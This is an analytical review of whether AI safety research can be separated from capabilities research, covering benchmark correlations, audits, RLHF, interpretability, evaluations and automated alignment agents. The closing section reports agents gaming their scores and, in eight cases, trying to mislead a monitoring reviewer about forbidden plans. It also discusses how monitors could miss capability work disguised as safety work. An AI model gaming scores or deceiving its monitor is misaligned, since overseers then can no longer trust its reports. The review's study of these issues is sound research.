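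Models of similar capability from different companies differed a good deal in safety. After allowing for capability, the company that made a model accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and over half for jailbreaks. These estimates come from seven companies with only a few models each, and the researchers don't claim that company policies caused the differences. But the differences are what one would expect if safety training affected the results as well as capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on how AI agents fail, also finds that safety training reduced vulnerability substantially more than general improvements in capability would predict.

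The later work therefore supports the general warning in *Safetywashing* better than it supports any particular number. Some scores described as safety scores still correlate strongly with capability and others don't, and changing the metric or the models can move a benchmark from one group to the other. The 2024 correlations for TruthfulQA or jailbreaks shouldn't be assumed to hold for a new model without new measurements. Wang and colleagues' main sample ended with models from 2025, so it doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026 either.

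### What a high correlation means for an audit

Suppose an auditor certifies chat models that reach a certain score on TruthfulQA. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, this would mostly select the more capable ones, because TruthfulQA correlates with capability at 0.81. WMDP correlates with capability at −0.89. By the same arithmetic that linked QuALITY to compute, the correlation between TruthfulQA and WMDP must be between −0.99 and −0.45, so the models that scored as more truthful tended to know more about weapons. An auditor who used only TruthfulQA, however independent, would tend to steer buyers towards models with more dangerous knowledge.

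A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities can still have valid uses. An auditor can truthfully tell a hospital how often a chatbot gives false medical answers, and it matters little to the hospital whether the chatbot improved through safety research or more training data. The correlation becomes a problem when the auditor treats the score as evidence that the developer's safety work succeeded, or that the model is safe in other respects.

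Many audits also use what the blog post calls diagnostic benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some level of ability. The post's analysis excluded these and covered benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon should be related to capability, since a model that knows no biology can't help. But if the test tracked general capability almost perfectly, it would be hard to tell whether it measured anything specific to weapons. The Frontier Model Forum addresses the same problem when it advises checking whether such tests measure only a general grasp of microbiology.

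To assess a developer's safety work, an auditor can compare its model with others of similar capability. Suppose the model scores 80 on a safety benchmark. If similarly capable models average 79, most of the score is expected from its capability. If they average 60, the developer has probably done something that others haven't, though the auditor would still need to find out what. Testing the same model before and after the safety work would be better, but outside auditors often lack access to earlier versions.

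The audit report should name the models used to calculate any correlation and explain how the auditor chose them, since a developer could otherwise ask for a comparison group that favors it. The report should also include at least one test on which more capable models tend to do worse, such as WMDP. If a developer had only trained a larger model, its score on that test would probably fall while its score on a test that favors capable models rose.

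## Disputed cases and the argument that safety and capabilities cannot be separated

Comparing similarly capable models can show whether a developer's safety work changed its model, but not what happens afterwards. For example, customers may buy more of the safer model, and the developer may spend the money on training a more capable one. Some researchers think effects like this make it impossible to do safety research without also advancing capabilities.

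### The argument from usefulness

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system is useful only if it does what people want.
2. Making a system do what people want is safety work.
3. So safety work makes AI systems more useful.
4. More useful systems attract customers and investment, which pay for faster capabilities research.
5. So safety work speeds up capabilities research.

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* reaches much the same conclusion more directly by calling safety and alignment themselves "AI capabilities". Nielsen (2025) argues the point more fully in *ASI existential risk*. He accepts that alignment research reduces some risks, but thinks it also makes advanced AI much easier to sell. He calls it "market-supplied safety" because AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for it. He worries less about AI escaping human control than about the power it would give its users,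 such as a cult that wanted to design a deadly virus. Other people can build systems without the same restrictions, or remove the restrictions cheaply, so he thinks alignment research hastens this danger without addressing it.

The first premise is too strong, since people already use chatbots that sometimes make things up, but the argument doesn't depend on it. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger" in which a badly aligned system isn't useful enough for anyone to have much reason to deploy it, but a partly aligned one is useful enough to deploy before anyone can trust it. Suppose a company won't use an agent that fails at one task in three, but would give a million tasks to an agent that fails at one in 50. The company would go from no failures to about 20,000. If the agent failed at only one task in a million, the company could expect about one failure.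 Partial progress on alignment can therefore be more dangerous than either no progress or a great deal of it.

The second premise is true of only some safety work. Removing knowledge of weapons from a model makes it do less of what some users want, and a better monitor for misbehaving agents does not change the agents. Neither has to make the model more capable, but both might help the developer commercially, because customers and regulators may accept a product they would otherwise have rejected. Safety work can therefore advance capabilities technically, by making models better at tasks, or commercially, by bringing in money. Benchmarks can measure only the technical effect.

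The conclusion also leaves out the size of the effect. Few people would want to stop a safety project that made dangerous systems arrive an hour sooner but also made them much less likely to cause a disaster.

Nielsen thinks some safety work can be separated from capabilities. He distinguishes work that makes AI companies more powerful from work that builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence, and favours the latter. His argument is against alignment research, particularly inside AI companies, and would not apply to most work on screening orders for dangerous viral sequences.

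### The argument from context

A different argument is that nobody can tell from the technology alone whether technical work improves safety. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) writes that researchers would like to find a technical field that is sure to help humanity, so that they needn't worry about how others apply their work. He says no field offers that guarantee, including alignment and technical safety. For example, an AI system that faithfully obeys its user can help that user build an unsafe system.

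Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. A phishing email may look like any other email asking someone to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

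Narayanan and Kapoor limit the claim more than their title suggests. They make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and say the argument applies less strongly to failures such as bias or a model cheating at its task. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use. The two positions are fairly close, since Narayanan and Kapoor also think that aligning models has some value.

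If safety depends on context, a higher score on a safety benchmark may not mean that anyone is safer, so the excess safety gain is less informative. But the argument from context also points to work that is easy to separate from capabilities research. For example, an email scanner that blocks malicious links protects people without making any language model better at writing.

### Training on human feedback

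Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training rewards the first model for answers the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, before he founded ARC. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

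Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to build simple solutions to find out how they fail, and that more ambitious methods use many of the same ingredients. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He also thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work in those years had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

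One commenter on Christiano's post strongly disagreed, guessing that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion in extra investment, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. The commenter estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought that a general increase of this size might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, and an increase in a single year by less than a week. The commenter replied that this money was perhaps three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards human-level AI. Even five times Christiano's two weeks is only ten weeks, though the commenter also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

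All of these figures are guesses. It is well documented that RLHF, a technique from alignment research, went into a very successful product, but how much it contributed to that success is still disputed. The best natural comparison is between OpenAI's earlier models text-davinci-002, which learned to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. Other commenters pointed out that the two models might also differ in their underlying training data, so even a large difference wouldn't have shown how much RLHF contributed. The critic later cited the bad behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that chatbots need RLHF to be commercially viable, but this relied on another user's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

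Christiano also argued that his work did little harm because other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway. A critic answered that in that case it did little good either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, can matter a lot. That is a fair reply, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so the defence has to show that having RLHF early helped alignment more than it helped capabilities.

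RLHF counts as safety research if judged by intent, topic or the team that developed it. The case is weaker if it is judged by measured effects, because training a model on its users' preferences tends to make it more capable. Comparing those effects with what would have happened anyway depends on guesses like Christiano's. He says that each RLHF project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure, and he doesn't claim that all work on RLHF is good for safety.

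### Interpretability

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model as it runs. Its findings might help people detect a deceptive model, but they might also help people build a more capable one, so researchers have argued about whether to publish them.

There is at least one documented case of the second effect. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes H3, a model design from December 2022 that was inspired by interpretability research and could handle longer texts than the transformer, the usual design. The designers of Mamba, a later and more efficient model in the same line, also cited interpretability research as an inspiration.

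This shows that capabilities researchers read interpretability papers and find them useful, but not that they needed those papers to find the same ideas, or that the ideas made the strongest models much better. One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* said that H3 shouldn't change anyone's view much, because nearly all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks lose to methods that simply use more computing power.

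The size of the externality also depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post from Stanford, credits the study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates different parts of a text, with "numerous fundamental improvements". It counts this work as interpretability while conceding that much of it was informal analysis mixed with intuition and trial and error. By that definition, almost any engineer who looks inside a model to find out why it performs badly is doing interpretability research. The post also defends the field against people who doubt its usefulness, and encourages researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. Such improvements could well make models more capable.

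Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI brings interpretability into training itself. OpenAI presumably expects the work to be useful, but any gain in performance is still conjecture.

Interpretability counts as safety research by topic, since most lists of safety research include it, but it has no single measured effect. A finding about how a model represents lies has no effect until someone uses it. Reading a model's internal activity doesn't change the model either, but Zou and colleagues used it to get more accurate answers. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* sensibly concluded that researchers should consider holding back a finding they strongly suspect would advance capabilities, but that the risk of this isn't high enough for the whole field to need special caution.

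### Evaluations as targets

An evaluation leaves the tested model unchanged, so it affects safety and capability only through how people respond to it. METR's time horizon, for example, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR publishes time horizons partly to warn of growing risks, but a developer might treat a longer one as a goal.

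This could go wrong in two ways. The developer might train its model on tasks that closely resemble METR's, raising the time horizon without making the model better at other work. METR's measure would then be misleading, but it wouldn't have advanced capabilities much. Or the developer might make its model better at long tasks in general, in which case the measure would still be accurate but would have encouraged the development that METR warns about.

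Fresh tasks could distinguish the two. If a model has a time horizon of eight hours on familiar tasks but only three on new ones of the same kind, its developer probably trained it too narrowly. If its time horizon is eight hours on both, the improvement is probably real, but this doesn't show that METR's measure caused it, because developers already have good commercial reasons to want agents that can work for a long time. Showing that the time horizon had itself become a target would require evidence from inside a company, such as a training plan that set a time horizon as its goal.

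Recent experiments show that aiming at a test can have either result. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents trained a small model to do better on six capability tests. The agents could see the model's scores on those tests but didn't know that the researchers would also use a second, hidden set. The model gained 51.4 points on the visible tests and 39.0 on the hidden ones. The developer's own trained version gained 50.6 and 38.7 points from the same starting model. The agents' gains therefore carried over to the hidden tests about as well as the developer's did.

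By contrast, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that agents aiming at a single safety benchmark didn't produce a result that generalised. They did better with three to five benchmarks from different sources. Neither experiment involved METR's tasks or a frontier developer's decisions, so they support only the general point that a broad set of tests makes a better target than a narrow one. But a broad test of capability is also a better guide for someone trying to build a more capable model.

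Evaluators can also advance capabilities more directly, while preparing a test. To find out how well a model could carry out a cyberattack, a tester may have to build the best hacking agent they can. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this work because it gives early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, though they acknowledge that it raises ethical problems. They add that developers have little reason to do it well, because a developer that finds its model useful for hacking will have to admit it and may be unable to prevent such use. They think outsiders may have better incentives, but note that until recently much of the evidence on biological risks from language models came from groups backed by a few like-minded funders.

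Running an evaluation passes the test of measured effects, but building a stronger hacking agent may not. The time horizon's effect on developers' plans is a conjecture, and would be small if developers were going to pursue longer tasks anyway.

### Automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues' study also bears on whether AI agents that do safety research could do capabilities research just as easily. For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattering the user, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small model to behave better. They tested each method in about half an hour on one processor and shared their results.

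The agents were scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score they closed:

closed fraction = (new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score)

They tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across the benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closed 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 33%, versus an ordinary average of 47%. A method that made no progress on any one benchmark would score zero.

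For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. On the seven failures for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human method, taking about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the 28 humans had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best would score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true level. The hidden benchmark is better evidence than the comparison with humans that the agents made real improvements.

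The study provides less evidence about separability. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly lowered a model's score in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but accepted any that raised it. A method that made a model 5% less deceptive and much better at mathematics would have passed. This check suited their purpose of avoiding damage to the models, but determining whether the methods were separable from capabilities would also require examining any gains.

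Chen and colleagues gave their agents safety goals. *Athanor* gives the best indication of what similar agents do with other goals.

| | Chen and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Five running on Claude Opus 4.8 for each failure | Four running on Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Goal | Higher scores on three to five safety benchmarks | Higher scores on six capability tests |
| Computing power | About 30 minutes on one processor per method | 32 processors for 104 hours |
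| Help from stronger models | Forbidden | Agents couldn't use them as teachers |
| Result on hidden tests | Better than the untrained model for all ten failures | 48.2 points, against 47.9 for the developer's version |

The two groups of agents worked in much the same way. Both read earlier results, wrote training programs, compared scores and built on each other's work. Both also used self-distillation, which trains a model on its own selected answers. A company with agents for the first task would have most of what it needed for the second, and would mainly have to change the tests and supply more computing power.

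But Opus 5.5 is a later model than Opus 4.8, so *Athanor* doesn't prove that the agents in the alignment study could have matched a developer's training. *PostTrainBench* (March 2026) suggests that earlier agents couldn't. Its best agent averaged 23.2% across the benchmarks, compared with 51.1% for the official models, although one agent beat a model's official version at the narrow task of calling software functions, by 89% to 67%. The tests and rules differed from those in *Athanor*, so the figures don't show how fast agents improved between March and October. The lead that the agents' model had over the developer's version in *Athanor* is also tiny, and under the settings that the agents worked with, their model was slightly behind, at 66.1 to 66.4.

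A more informative experiment would give the same agents the same computing power and two sets of instructions, one for improving results on safety benchmarks and one for improving results on capability tests. If the agents closed half the gap on both, that would suggest that automation helps safety and capabilities research about equally, at least where progress is easy to score.

Much safety research isn't easy to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that people can't reliably judge the results of some important alignment tasks. Automated research could then look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, even if no agent intends to deceive. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

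Suppose agents work ten times as fast as people on tasks that a test can score, and do no other work. If tests can score half of safety research and 90% of capabilities research, safety research would become about 1.8 times as fast and capabilities research about 5.3 times as fast. A company that gave both departments equal access to agents could still fall further behind on safety. Nobody knows the real proportions, so this effect of automation is a conjecture, unlike the measured reductions in deception.

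The agents and the methods they discover require separate judgments. A method that reduces deception and leaves capability unchanged passes the test of measured effects, no matter who or what invented it. The agents are general research tools. They pass only the test of intent, and only while their owner intends to use them for safety.

### Work that adds little capability

The four cases make it hard to believe that safety and capabilities research are completely separate, but they don't show that the two overlap equally in all work. An effective defence outside the model, such as an email scanner, has almost no technical effect on the model's capability. The same is true of the attacks that METR and Redwood staff made on OpenAI's monitor, and of removing knowledge of weapons, if the developer can do it without damaging the rest of the model.

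A defender of the inseparability argument can reply that all of these still have a commercial effect. If OpenAI trusts its monitor more, it may let its agents do more work, and the income could pay for the next model. This is a good reason not to describe any safety work as having no externality. But the commercial effect must also vary, and safety work that uncovers problems may well slow capabilities research. A monitor that finds agents misbehaving more often than expected could lead a company to delay a product, and a test that reveals a serious danger could persuade a government to restrict the product.

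The total effect of safety research on capabilities depends on how much of it there is. Christiano argued that its accidental contribution should be small, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed capabilities up. If five of every 100 researchers work on safety, and each contributes a fifth as much to capabilities as one of the others, together they account for about 1% of progress in capabilities. If a quota raised their number to 25, their share would rise to about 6%, but total progress would fall by a sixth because there would be fewer capabilities researchers. Safety work that contributes moderately to capabilities can therefore still slow them down if it takes people or computing power away from capabilities research. It would speed them up if the safety researchers joined the field without reducing the number of capabilities researchers, or if their work attracted enough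 new investment.

### Restricted publication and separate teams

Researchers who worry about externalities could publish less. Anthropic, for example, has said that it treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish and weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI development. Some people have suggested sharing sensitive interpretability findings only among researchers who promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

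Withholding a finding makes most sense when the finding is specific, clearly useful for capabilities and unlikely to occur to others soon. But outsiders can't check unpublished work, and safety researchers elsewhere can't use it. A frontier developer that keeps its safety team's training method secret can still use the method while denying it to rivals, which gives the developer a commercial reason for secrecy. Withholding work would also conflict with AI Futures Project's proposal that companies publish the work they count towards a safety quota.

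Chen and colleagues published the code for their automated research system, and someone could presumably adapt it to pursue capability tests. But Zhou and colleagues, some of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, described their own system only two months later, and the agents they used were commercially available. Withholding the code would probably have made the alignment results harder to check without delaying capabilities research for long.

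Separate safety teams make it easier to see how much a company spends on safety, and they let safety researchers report to someone who isn't responsible for launching products, but they don't stop ideas from spreading. Christiano recalls that some members of his team at OpenAI began applying RLHF to products and that this effort then became a separate team, so the technique moved with the people who understood it. Separate organisations might do better, since an outside group can decide what to share. But a group like Goodfire that works on a developer's training runs has to share its results with the developer for the work to be useful.

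With AI agents, the same model can work for both teams, so the separation would have to come from controls on what each agent may do. In Chen and colleagues' system, a monitor already reads each proposed training program and approves it only if it follows the rules, and any later change requires new approval. A company could add a rule against programs that aim to raise general capability, but the monitor would have to recognise such programs even when an agent described them as safety work.

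Agents sometimes misdescribe their work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most involved resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these eight attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard. The agents, the monitor that approved their programs and the model that confirmed the cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8 and could miss the same things, so the true rate of cheating may be higher. A company that relied on this kind of monitor to keep capabilities work out of its safety budget would do well to have a person, or another developer's model, check a sample of what the monitor approved.
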